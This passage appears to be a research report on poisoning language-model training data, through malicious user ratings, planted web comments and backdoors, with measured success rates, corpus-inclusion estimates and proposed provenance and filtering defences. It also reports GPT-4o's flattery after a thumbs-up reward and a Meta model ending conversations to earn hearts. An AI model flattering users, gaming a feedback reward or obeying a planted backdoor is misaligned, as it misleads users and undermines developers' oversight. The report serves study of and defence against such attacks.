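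Hilel and colleagues also planted four false financial stories, including a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500. The model's preference for the false headlines rose from 34% to 80.7%. The high starting figure shows that the model was already unreliable on such questions, which the team attributes to its small size.

An earlier version of the paper reports how this result changed with the amount of honest data, based on 240 training runs for each mixture. The attack succeeded 85% of the time when 1,000 poisoned examples were mixed with 2,000 ordinary ones, and 73% of the time when they were mixed with 10,000. Five times as much honest feedback reduced the success rate by only 12 percentage points, probably because none of it was about the four stories, so none of it contradicted them.

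The third target was computer code. The team rated up code that skipped a check on whether a program had connected to the genuine server, and rated down code that kept the check. The attack's success rate rose from 3% or less to between 53% and 60%. The paper states that a few hundred ratings are enough to produce unsafe code, but the 53% result came from a training set of 5,000 examples, 2,000 of them poisoned. The main experiment used 200 poisoned examples.

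The tuning method also made a large difference. When the team repeated the attack with DPO, the success rate was at most 11%. A developer who uses another method, or a reward model, can't assume that the KTO figures apply.

### What developers do with ratings

Commercial developers train on ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), an OpenAI statement, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of how the company teaches its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, rating an answer lets the company use the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years when a user rates an answer.

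The best-known effect of user ratings on a commercial model was unintended. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery.

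This is evidence that ratings can help change a widely used model, although nobody was attacking it and the ratings were only one of several causes. The change also got through OpenAI's checks. The model did well on standard tests and trial users liked it, though a few expert testers thought it felt slightly wrong. A false belief about one obscure subject would be harder to notice than a personality change that affected every conversation.

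*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model on a million examples from its Meta AI chatbot, about 100,000 of which had received a heart reaction from a user. Meta then used this model, along with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, to tune a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The version that gave hearts the most weight got 28% more of them from real users. It also began ending conversations unnecessarily, because people often give hearts to friendly goodbyes. The share of its messages that contained "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

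Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial", but they did no major filtering. They had tried removing ratings that punished the chatbot for properly refusing a request, found that this helped very little, and relied instead on the safety reward, which is meant to penalise harmful answers. That reward might catch dangerous advice, but there is no obvious reason it would penalise a calm, false sentence about an animal.

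Meta was more cautious with the characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) used judgements from trained annotators as the main reward because user signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering. They used thumbs-up data only to help choose which candidate answers to include in a training set. They also removed nearly identical prompts and limited each character to 3% of the conversations. These steps were meant to keep the data varied, but they would also make it harder for one person to fill a dataset with repeated prompts.

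The coding company Cursor trains its Composer model more directly on user reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning these reactions into rewards and releasing a retrained version as often as every five hours. Each version must first pass tests for significant losses in performance, but the company's account doesn't mention screening for malicious users. A planted habit that appeared in only one type of code might not lower the test scores at all.

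### Would it work on a large chatbot?

Nobody appears to have published a case in which an attacker changed a commercial model through ratings. Hilel and colleagues simulated the ratings and trained only a small model. They also prompted GPT-5 but couldn't retrain it, so that test doesn't show whether ratings would alter a model of its size. They acknowledge that developers may already have filters that stop the attack.

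The poisoned share in the experiments was also very high. In the main experiment, 200 poisoned examples made up 10% of the data. The same number would have made up 0.02% of Meta's heart-reaction dataset, where an attacker would have needed more than 100,000 to reach 10%. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds false preferences to a fixed dataset may need a large number of them.

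However, few people rate answers. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart, so an attacker who gave hearts to 200 answers would supply as many as ordinary users give to 200,000 messages. The financial-news results also suggest that the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share when no other ratings concern the same subject. But the 73% success rate came from a mixture that was 9% poisoned, and the lowest poisoned share tested was about 0.1%, so extending these results to 0.02% is a guess.

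The ordinary examples probably also counteracted the poisoning less than real ratings would. Hilel and colleagues took them from UltraFeedback, which Zephyr had already trained on, because they should barely affect the model's existing behaviour. Real ratings would change that behaviour in many new ways, which might weaken the planted answer.

There is better evidence that a reward given in one narrow setting can affect a large model's answers elsewhere. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' unusually frequent use of goblin metaphors to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when that personality was switched on, but during training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The training data for GPT-5.5 was later found to contain many examples with the word. This supports only one step of the attack,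 the spread from a special setting to ordinary answers, because the reward didn't come from users and it made a word more common rather than a false claim.

A small model tuned with KTO on largely unfiltered ratings looks vulnerable. The attack is plausible against a large commercial chatbot, but the published results aren't enough to estimate how many ratings it would take.

### How developers could screen ratings

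Hilel and colleagues recommend caution with unfiltered feedback and call on developers to assess and reduce the risk. They propose only general measures and tested none of them. They contacted major providers before publishing.

As a first step, a developer can limit how many ratings each account contributes, though this can conflict with privacy. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it. A developer that does this needs to look for suspicious accounts before removing the IDs, or keep an anonymous label that groups each person's ratings. An attacker with many accounts could still get around the limit.

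Developers could also have another model check whether each highly rated answer deserves its rating. This might catch insecure code, but it could also discard the most useful feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared answers that a model had revised with and without users' comments. When a mistake could be fixed only with the comments, model judges often preferred the uncorrected answer. A judge with this weakness might reject an honest user's correction as well as a planted claim, because both are unfamiliar to it.

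*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes making the tuning itself more robust, with versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of reversed preferences, where an attacker has changed which of two existing answers counts as better. This protection may not work against Hilel and colleagues' attack, because the user in that attack also influences what the answers contain.

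A more specific check would compare each rated answer with the user's message. If the answer mostly repeats a claim the user supplied, the rating is weak evidence of what the model does unprompted, and the developer could leave it out of training. This would also remove some honest ratings of translations and edited text, and nobody has published a test of how much of the attack the check would stop.

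## How much planted text reaches a training corpus, and what it changes

User ratings go straight to the developer, but text on a web page reaches a model only if a crawler collects it, extraction software keeps it and the page passes the filters. Graf and colleagues estimated the inclusion probability for comments on other people's web pages, which is the chance that content placed on the web ends up in a finished training corpus.

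### From a comment section to a corpus

The estimate multiplies three probabilities, the second and third of which apply only to pages that got through the step before:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

To estimate how much planted text reaches a training corpus, the team scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They simulated planting by replacing comments in saved copies of pages with their own short questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words. The extraction software kept 71.9% of these.

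The team then ran the pages through the filters that the Allen Institute for AI had used for Olmo 3. The general rules let through 28.8% of the pages, the language filters 40.4% of those, and the quality filter 47.1% of what was left. That makes 5.5% overall, so:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

(The paper's introduction gives 0.15% and doesn't explain the difference.)

The 0.13% is an average over all pages, most of which have no comment section. A comment that appears on a page has about a 4% chance of getting through the last two steps. Its content seems to have little effect on filtering. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, and Graf and colleagues found no significant effect from replacing those comments with planted ones.

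The 3.4% estimate is probably too high for this pipeline. The simulation started with pages already in the snapshot, so it doesn't account for the chance that a site's spam filter would remove the comment or that the crawler wouldn't return after it was posted. The estimate also includes sites that require an account. In a separate count, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comment sections accepted comments without an account. Other developers' crawlers and filters could give quite different results.

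Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is a larger share than Wikipedia's 0.067% of the Olmo 3 data. But to reach 0.13%, someone would have to comment on every page in the crawl that allows comments, and a 37-word comment is much less text than an encyclopedia article.

Adverts placed automatically by an outside network failed as a route into the corpus. Common Crawl's saved pages contained more than a million advertising slots, and none held a text advert. The team then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser so that the adverts would appear, but most sat in separate frames whose text doesn't become part of the page. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, none of it written by advertisers. The test didn't cover sponsored articles, which a site publishes as part of its own content.

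### Which step each defence affects

Graf and colleagues propose several defences but didn't test them. Each lowers one of the three factors.

| Defence | Who could apply it | Factor it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts, posting limits and moderation | Site owners and comment platforms | Page has comments open to an attacker |
| Removing comments, or filtering them separately from the page | Dataset makers | Extraction keeps the comment |
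| Giving less weight to pages with open comment forms | Dataset makers | Page passes the filters |
| Comparing copies of a page from different crawls | Dataset makers | Page passes the filters |

Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the result. WordPress alone could reduce the result substantially, since 85% of the pages with comment sections run on it. Dataset makers could bring the second factor close to zero by removing all comments, but they would also lose much genuine discussion.

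Another common step is to have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. This also removes some kinds of planted text, though it works better on text that looks strange than on false claims. When Graf and colleagues tried it, strings of random characters survived in only 1.2% of documents. Claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%, because they were already ordinary sentences.

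### Why 250 documents can be enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of planted documents could poison a model, whatever the size of its training corpus. Researchers had previously described the amount of planted text as a share of the corpus. If an attack needs a fixed share, large models are hard to poison, because even 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens.

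"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch on text that included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a particular phrase, the trigger, appears. Here the trigger made the model write gibberish. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but did not work with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

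A second test continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and used a different behaviour, switching from English to German. Again, the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the training data.

Graf and colleagues combine this result with their own inclusion probability of 0.13% and calculate that getting 250 documents into a corpus would take about 190,000 attempts, which they consider feasible. However, nobody has shown that 250 comments would create a backdoor. The documents Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens, many times longer than a 37-word comment, and contained long stretches of random text, which rewriting removes.

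A gibberish backdoor is easy to teach. The trigger appears almost nowhere else in the corpus, so no clean text contradicts what the model learns to write after it, and adding more clean text does little to weaken the backdoor. A false claim about a well-covered subject is different because the model also trains on thousands of pages that contradict it, so the number of planted documents needed would probably rise with the number of accurate ones. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents.

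Data voids fall between these cases, since a planted page there competes with almost as little other text as a trigger does. A small number of documents might be enough, but none of these studies tested a data void.

### Planting a preference between two brands

To test whether planted text can change a simple belief, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included passages favouring one brand over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the planted brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models scored close to 50%, so they had almost no preference.

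The models then went through instruction tuning on clean examples of good answers. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the score when it made up 0.1% of pretraining tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
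| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The effect was about the same at every model size before tuning, but the two largest models lost most of it afterward. A shift of 2.6 points is hard to distinguish from noise in a test with 20 questions for each of three brand pairs. When the planted text had no labels marking it as a question and answer, the largest model showed no effect after tuning.

Using a hundredth of the dose reduced the largest model's shift before tuning only from 19.0 points to 11.2. The results also suggest that the amount of planted text matters more than its share of the corpus, which is consistent with what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors. The 709-million-parameter model at a dose of 0.001% and the 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% trained on similar amounts of planted text, roughly 280,000 and 260,000 tokens. The larger model trained on eleven times as much other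 text, yet it shifted by 11.1 points, compared with 9.5 for the smaller one. But these models had no real preference to overcome, so we can infer little from them about how much text would change a well-established fact.

The doses were large compared with what comments could plausibly deliver. The researchers used 40 short passages for each pair of brands, and at the 0.1% dose the largest model must have been trained on each passage tens of thousands of times. Even the lowest dose is about 10,000 copies, if a passage is around 50 tokens long. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, it would take roughly eight million attempts to get that many into a corpus. Because the researchers added the passages after filtering, this part of the study shows what such text does once it is in a corpus, but doesn't show that comments could put enough of it there.

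### What survives later training

Graf and colleagues took their brand test from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), an earlier study with a more worrying result. In that study, Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models with up to seven billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted, and then tuned the models on clean example answers and clean preference data.

Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after tuning. One made a model write gibberish after a trigger, one made it repeat private instructions, and one made it favour a chosen product or a false claim, such as that California is larger than Texas. The gibberish attack lasted even when planted text made up only 0.001% of the training data. The fourth attack was meant to make models comply with harmful requests, but safety training removed that behaviour.

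It is unclear why planted beliefs survived tuning in one study and mostly faded in the other. Both studies compared the probabilities of two competing statements rather than reading the models' answers, but their models differed in size and amount of training text, and the teams used different tuning data. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's size and how well beliefs persisted, whereas Graf and colleagues found that tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. Varying one of these factors at a time would help explain the difference. Planted beliefs can evidently survive some kinds of tuning, but it is not yet known how well they would survive a commercial developer's much longer process.

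Backdoors can be harder to remove. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models that issue commands to a computer and planted a rule that made them run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. All the later training was clean and broadly followed the Olmo 3 recipe, including reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks.

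When planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, the largest model (4 billion parameters) issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. A second kind of trigger worked much less well, at 10.5% in the largest model. Without a trigger, the models almost never issued the command. They also did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

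| Study | What the planted text taught | Largest model | Planted share of tokens | Effect after clean tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Four behaviours, including false beliefs | 7 billion | 0.1% | Measurable for three of the four |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 13 billion | 0.00016% | Not tested |
| Graf and colleagues | Preference for a brand | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 2.6 points, down from 19.0 |
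| Hu and colleagues | A harmful command after a trigger | 4 billion | 0.1% | At least one success in 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts |

The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' study grew stronger with model size, while the brand preferences became easier to remove. This may be because clean tuning data contains many ordinary questions and answers, which might undo a planted preference, but never contains the trigger, so the model doesn't learn to ignore it. The attack that safety training removed also had a trigger, but it depended on the model complying with harmful requests, which safety training directly teaches models to refuse.

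More pretraining on clean text can also weaken a backdoor. In the language-switching test, Souly and colleagues found that the effect slowly declined after the planted examples stopped, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed the examples in. They don't draw a general rule from three cases. All the models in the table are small by commercial standards, so we can't infer much from either trend about the largest current models.

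### Machine-written text that nobody planted

Even without an attacker, later models also train on text that earlier models wrote. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text written or edited by AI, based on an analysis of 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

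*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, compared with Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 32.8% for pages only in English. Both teams used Common Crawl and the same detection program, so the threefold difference shows how much the estimate depends on other choices of method. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English, left out pages with very little text, and corrected for both missed AI text and false alarms. They estimated the false alarms from pages saved before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text.

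Including old pages also lowers the overall share of pages with signs of AI authorship. Bestvater and colleagues found such signs on more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release.

AI text is more common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues estimate it at 27.5% of pages in the least-connected group of domains and 11.6% in the best-connected. It is also more common on .com sites (29.5%) than on American government and university sites (about 6%).

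These are shares of the crawl, and the share in a finished training corpus could be higher or lower. A filter that favours well-connected sites would remove some of the AI text, while one that favours fluent prose might keep more of it. The share also depends on when the pages were crawled. Visokay and colleagues' growth rate implies that about 11% of pages contained AI text in January 2025, shortly after the last snapshot used for Olmo 3. A late-2026 snapshot would have more than twice that share.

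Most of this text is presumably harmless, and AI-written pages can be accurate. But they can also carry model errors back into training data, as with the copied instructions for the non-existent package react-codeshift. More broadly, Visokay and colleagues expect older models to increasingly shape the style and conventions of newer ones.

### What happens when models train on model output

In the extreme case, developers train each new model only on text from the previous one, and the models degrade in a way researchers call model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the best-known experiments on this, which Shumailov and colleagues published in 2024. Rare events disappeared from the models' output first. After more rounds of training, the output lost most of its variety and no longer resembled the original data.

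A simple statistical example shows why it happens. Suppose a program draws *n* numbers from a bell curve, fits a new curve to them, draws *n* numbers from the new curve, and so on. A sample tends to miss the extremes, so the fitted curve is on average slightly too narrow. With the standard maximum-likelihood fit, the expected variance (a measure of the spread) after *t* rounds is:

variance after *t* rounds = original variance × (1 − 1/*n*)^*t*

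With 100 numbers per round, the curve's expected variance halves in about 69 rounds. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes the end point, where the curve shrinks to a single value. Each round loses some information about the original data that later rounds cannot restore.

Developers usually keep their human-written data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models tended towards collapse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when the output accumulated alongside the original human data. The latter result held across several model sizes and designs. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites further work showing that a regular supply of new human data also prevents collapse.

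Other researchers are less reassured. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which models collapse even when trained on a mix of real and synthetic data, and another argument that accumulating data only delays collapse. *Context Collapse* describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data.

This disagreement is partly about the word "collapse", which researchers apply to several different failures, according to a critique cited in *Context Collapse*. A model's errors can stay within limits, as the optimists show, even when extra data stops helping, as the pessimists show. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that a model trained on accumulated data can avoid collapse and still do worse than one trained on human data alone.

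Any further training changes a model, so experiments on the effects of training data need a control. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) trains two lines of models from the same starting point and on the same number of tokens, one on its own output and the other on new human text. A difference between the two lines can then be attributed to the source of the data.

### Does planted text pass from one model to the next?

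When language models write the training data for new models, rare information gets lost, and Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* that planted falsehoods mostly do too. They poisoned language models in standard ways and had them write training data for new ones. The planted content appeared in less than 0.1% of that data.

Little planted content passes into training data that a model generates, because developers produce this data by asking the model a broad range of questions. In collections of questions used for this purpose, only 0.00% to 0.24% were relevant to the planted content. Liang and colleagues conclude that planting more text in the model that generates the data wouldn't help the attacker, who doesn't choose the questions. They also show that an attack designed to spread can get around this protection.

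Planted content can spread more easily if it appears in ordinary output. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) tested this with image generators that had learned to add a logo to their pictures. A second model, trained on generated pictures that contained the logo, also produced it, and the logo persisted better when the first model had added it more often. The test doesn't show what would happen if such pictures were a small part of a large web dataset.

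People also influence the loop by choosing which output to keep. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, studied what happens when some of them choose maliciously. If people choose from a very large number of outputs in each round, the probability of an output *x* changes as follows:

new *p*(*x*) = old *p*(*x*) × [(1 − φ) × *e*^*r*(*x*) ÷ average of *e*^*r* + φ × *e*^*s*(*x*) ÷ average of *e*^*s*]

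Here φ is the share of malicious users, *r* measures how much honest users like an output, and *s* measures how much malicious users like it. With no malicious users, outputs that users like more than average become more common in every round. The model still moves towards what honest users want if malicious users' choices mostly agree with everyone else's, but this is not guaranteed if they choose the opposite.

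Wei and Zhang tested this on small pictures in ten categories, with simulated users who preferred some categories to others. In each round, a model made 50,000 pictures and then trained on the 25,000 that the users selected. When the selections were honest, the model made more pictures from the favourite category. When an attacker reversed a carefully chosen 20% of the preferences, the model eventually produced mostly the least popular categories. Reversing a random 20% did less damage, and its effects varied a good deal between runs. The pictures stayed about as clear as before, so a check on image quality would not have revealed the problem.

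Adding real pictures, the usual remedy for collapse, only partly helped. It moved the mix of categories back towards that of the real data, but not towards what honest users preferred. So human data can prevent a loss of variety without correcting a biased selection. However, the study's setup was very different from a chatbot's. Its users followed a formula and its models made only small images, whereas a developer tuning a language model on ratings also uses many other kinds of data.

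### The steps that nobody has joined

No published study has followed planted text from a live web page, through the crawl and the filters, to a changed answer from a tuned model. Graf and colleagues come closest, but they studied inclusion in the corpus and its effect on a model in separate experiments. In the other pretraining experiments, researchers put the planted text straight into the corpus, bypassing the web and the filters. No one has shown that a mistake in one model's output spread across the web and made a later model more likely to repeat it.

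Developers could measure some of the missing steps themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers include harmless backdoors in large training runs, at several doses, and check which ones remain in the finished model. That would measure persistence at commercial scale, which outside researchers can't afford to do. A developer could also measure inclusion by putting harmless, made-up statements on its own websites before a crawl and looking for them in the filtered corpus.

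## Checking where training data came from

Apart from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, the Olmo 3 pipeline filters pages by how they read, not by who controls them, so a planted page in fluent English can pass as easily as an honest one. Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, who controlled the source, and whether the data has changed since. Developers can use this record to reject data before training or to trace a problem afterwards. But the record doesn't show whether a statement is true, and many of the planted pages were false when they first appeared.

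### Checksums

Checksums are a very good defence against split-view poisoning, which Carlini and colleagues simulated with expired domains. A download program can reject any image that has changed since the dataset's makers recorded its checksum.

But checksums work only if people verify them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two of the oldest datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied, already had checksums. Neither came with an official download program, so people used scripts that others had written. The researchers found that, for each dataset, only one of the six most popular scripts could verify the checksums.

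This check also discards harmless images, and in CC-3M it lost 62% of those still online this way. A perceptual hash would discard fewer, because it is a code that stays roughly the same when someone resizes or re-saves a picture. COYO-700M includes these codes, but Carlini and colleagues argue that they wouldn't stop an attacker, who could alter a malicious picture until its code matched.

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends that dataset makers also download their listed files again from time to time and remove anything that has changed or flag it for review. This moves the work from thousands of users to one maintainer, who may have a lot to check. About 183 million images in LAION-400M had changed noticeably within a year of the dataset's release, so people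 could review only a small sample of them.

A checksum also can't detect a falsehood that was already in the file when the checksum was computed. Wikimedia's checksums will match an export that contains a false edit, and a malicious package will match its own checksum. Ordinary web text usually has no trusted original to compare with.

The method also assumes that the dataset's maintainer is honest. Carlini and colleagues suggest, but did not build, a public log of every address, caption and checksum, similar to the logs used to detect improperly issued website certificates. Anyone could then notice if a maintainer gave different lists to different users.

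### Changes of owner

Registration records show when someone last bought a domain. That date is most useful combined with a change in content, because changed content alone is too common to mean much. In LAION-400M, 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one altered image.

Carlini and colleagues used this combination to search for real attacks. In CC-3M it flagged the domain whose new owner was serving adverts. When they compared exact checksums instead of visual similarity, it flagged two more domains, both still held by their original owners, who had let the registration lapse and re-saved their pictures. Three domains are few enough to check by hand, but the search covered only domains with more than ten images, and there was no known attack to find.

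A developer could use the same check on text. For example, the website of the Ashland Daily Tidings, a defunct newspaper, now carries AI-generated articles under the paper's name. A developer could compare the date of each crawled page with the domain's registration history, then keep the newspaper's own articles and review whatever appeared after the domain's sale. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on a text corpus.

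Such a test would probably raise many alarms, because people buy so many expired domains, and it would miss a site that changed hands when someone bought the whole company. It also can't help with content that people publish on domains they registered themselves, such as the Hanover Institute's site or the journalist Thomas Germain's page about hot dogs.

### Snapshots that are harder to time

If Wikimedia copied Wikipedia's articles in random order, an attacker would have to keep a false edit in place for the whole copying period to be sure of success. Carlini and colleagues estimate the share of articles this would protect as:

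share protected = 1 − (average time to undo a bad edit ÷ time to copy everything)

English Wikipedia's editors took about 2.5 hours on average to undo a bad edit, so spreading the copying of articles over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them. Spreading it over 48 hours would raise this only to about 95%. These estimates assume that nobody restores the edit, but an attacker with several accounts could do so and weaken the protection.

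The alternative, holding the finished copy for a day, works only if trusted editors make the later corrections. If anyone could make them, an attacker could use that day to delete accurate text.

A day's delay matters little for a file released only once or twice a month. The larger weakness is that both methods depend on someone noticing the false edit. They would work least well against subtle errors, in articles that get little attention, and in languages with few editors.

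The NSA recommends both methods to organisations that publish such snapshots. It also tells users to accept only snapshots that a trusted party has verified, but doesn't name anyone who verifies Wikipedia's.

### Comparing copies of a page

Common Crawl visits many pages repeatedly, so developers can compare one copy with the next. Graf and colleagues suggest treating a page as riskier when new comments appear between crawls. Most new comments are honest, so their presence would be a poor reason to delete anything, but it could help a developer choose which text to filter more strictly.

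Developers could also keep only text that appears in two successive crawls. This would remove many false edits and spam comments that moderators deleted between the crawls, but it would also delay all new text by at least one crawl. Nobody has measured how much poisoned text it would remove.

Carlini and colleagues and the NSA also suggest comparing sites, for example by trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites. A similar rule for text would have excluded Germain's original article and the first blog posts about bixonimania, the invented eyelid disease. It would also exclude true information that only one site has published, such as a small company's documentation.

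The rule works badly against anyone who copies text on a large scale. The Pravda network has about 150 sites, and the instructions to install react-codeshift, a package that didn't exist, spread to 237 repositories without any attacker. If a developer only counted sources, the network's claims and the instructions would both look well supported. The developer also needs to know whether the sources are independent, which means finding out who controls them.

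### Treating comments separately

Extraction software usually merges an article and its comments into one document. Graf and colleagues propose that the software recognise the comments and either drop them or filter them separately by quality and date. The article could then stay in the corpus even if the comments were removed.

This rule is the most direct defence against the simulated attack. If a developer extended it to all text from users, it would exclude a great deal of useful discussion, because that text is the content of forums and question-and-answer sites.

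Giving less weight to pages with open comment forms would affect under 1% of pages, based on Graf and colleagues' counts, but it would penalise articles even if nobody had misused their comment forms.

Both proposals are precautions, since the published evidence for this route is a simulation and not an attack that somebody caught.

### Exclusion lists

An exclusion list names sites that a developer or search system will not use. It takes little effort to apply and is suited to operations that investigators have already identified. A list containing the Pravda network's domains would have kept those sites out of a training corpus from the day a developer adopted it.

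GDI proposes continually updating a list as new sites appear, and calls this a partial solution. In its test on Claude's live search, the listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one answer with it. But the list made no clear difference to how often the answers agreed with the false claim.

Copies probably explain part of this, because other sites may already have published a blocked domain's text. The operator can also move to a new domain.

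Developers could filter by text instead of by domain. Software that removes near copies could compare each new page with articles from excluded sites and drop the pages that match. This would catch a copy on an unknown domain, though not a translation or a summary. It could also remove a newspaper article that quoted the propaganda to refute it. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how quickly excluded text reappears elsewhere, or how much of it such matching would catch.

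The Latvian company Tilde found that domain lists weren't enough, so it then removed whole subject areas from its Russian text. This doesn't require knowing every domain, but it also removes honest writing about war, politics and history.

Someone also has to decide what goes on the list. The choice is fairly easy for sites under sanctions and harder for a site like the Hanover Institute's, which cites real sources but argues for one side.

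### Preferring older text

A developer can exclude web text from after a certain date. An attacker who studies today's models can't add pages to a crawl from 2021, and hardly any of the text in that crawl came from a language model. Common Crawl records when it collected each page. That date is safer to rely on than the one printed on the page, which the site's owner can set to anything.

The cut-off has to apply to the content rather than to the list of links to it. LAION-400M dates from 2021, but anyone who downloads its images today gets whatever the linked sites now serve.

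A model with an old training cut-off knows less about recent events. In the study of repository names described earlier, models without search usually got the owners of recent repositories wrong and rarely made that mistake with older ones. An old cut-off could therefore reduce the risk of planted training text but increase the risk of invented names. Search would fill some of the gaps, but the model could then retrieve a planted page.

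A shorter delay, in which developers hold new pages for some months before using them, would have fewer drawbacks and would help when people discover a problem quickly. The false instructions for react-codeshift circulated for three months before a researcher traced them. Other mistakes last much longer. The journal *Cureus* took 16 months to retract the paper that presented bixonimania as real.

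Graf and colleagues mention filtering comments by date, but nobody appears to have tested a general cut-off date as a defence against poisoning. Developers would need to know how much poisoned text and how much useful knowledge each extra month of delay removes, and nobody has published this trade-off.

### Signed records

Publishers can attach to a file a signed record of who made it and how they edited it. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and the records are usually called Content Credentials. The signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so software can detect later changes to the file or its record.

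Signatures could help with expired domains. Someone who buys a photographer's old domain doesn't get the photographer's key, so they can't sign a replacement picture in the photographer's name. But the check is useful only if the original picture was signed. A developer who rejected every unsigned file today would probably exclude most of the web.

A file with a valid signature can also contain false claims. The NSA warns in its guidance that such a record gives context about a file's origin but can't, by itself, show that the content is true. The Hanover Institute could sign its reports, and *Cureus* could have signed the paper about the invented disease. Both signatures would correctly identify the publisher, but that would be of little use to a developer who didn't already have an opinion of the publisher.

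### Testing filters on poisoned data

Filters that inspect the text itself don't need to know where it came from, and they can work well when poisoned text looks unusual. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two such filters on a standard set of poisoned examples containing an odd trigger word. One looked for words that were unusually common, and the other used a language model as a judge. Both caught every poisoned example.

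The team then tried filters on data with nothing visibly wrong. They used a model with a planted preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, to answer ordinary requests, and removed every answer in which they could detect the preference. Other models trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference. Models trained on clean data hardly ever named the planted subject when the team asked for a favourite in 50 different ways.

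The table gives averages for two GPT-4.1 models and four subjects.

| What the team did to the poisoned data | How often models named the planted favourite |
|---|---|
| Removed a random 10%, as a baseline | 58% |
| Filtered by word frequency | 59% |
| The same, adjusted to this attack | 60% |
| Filtered with a model as judge | 57% |
| The same, with the attack explained to the judge | 51% |
| Had another model rewrite every answer | 36% |

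None of these filters flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples. The ordinary judge flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, so its flags were almost no evidence of this attack.

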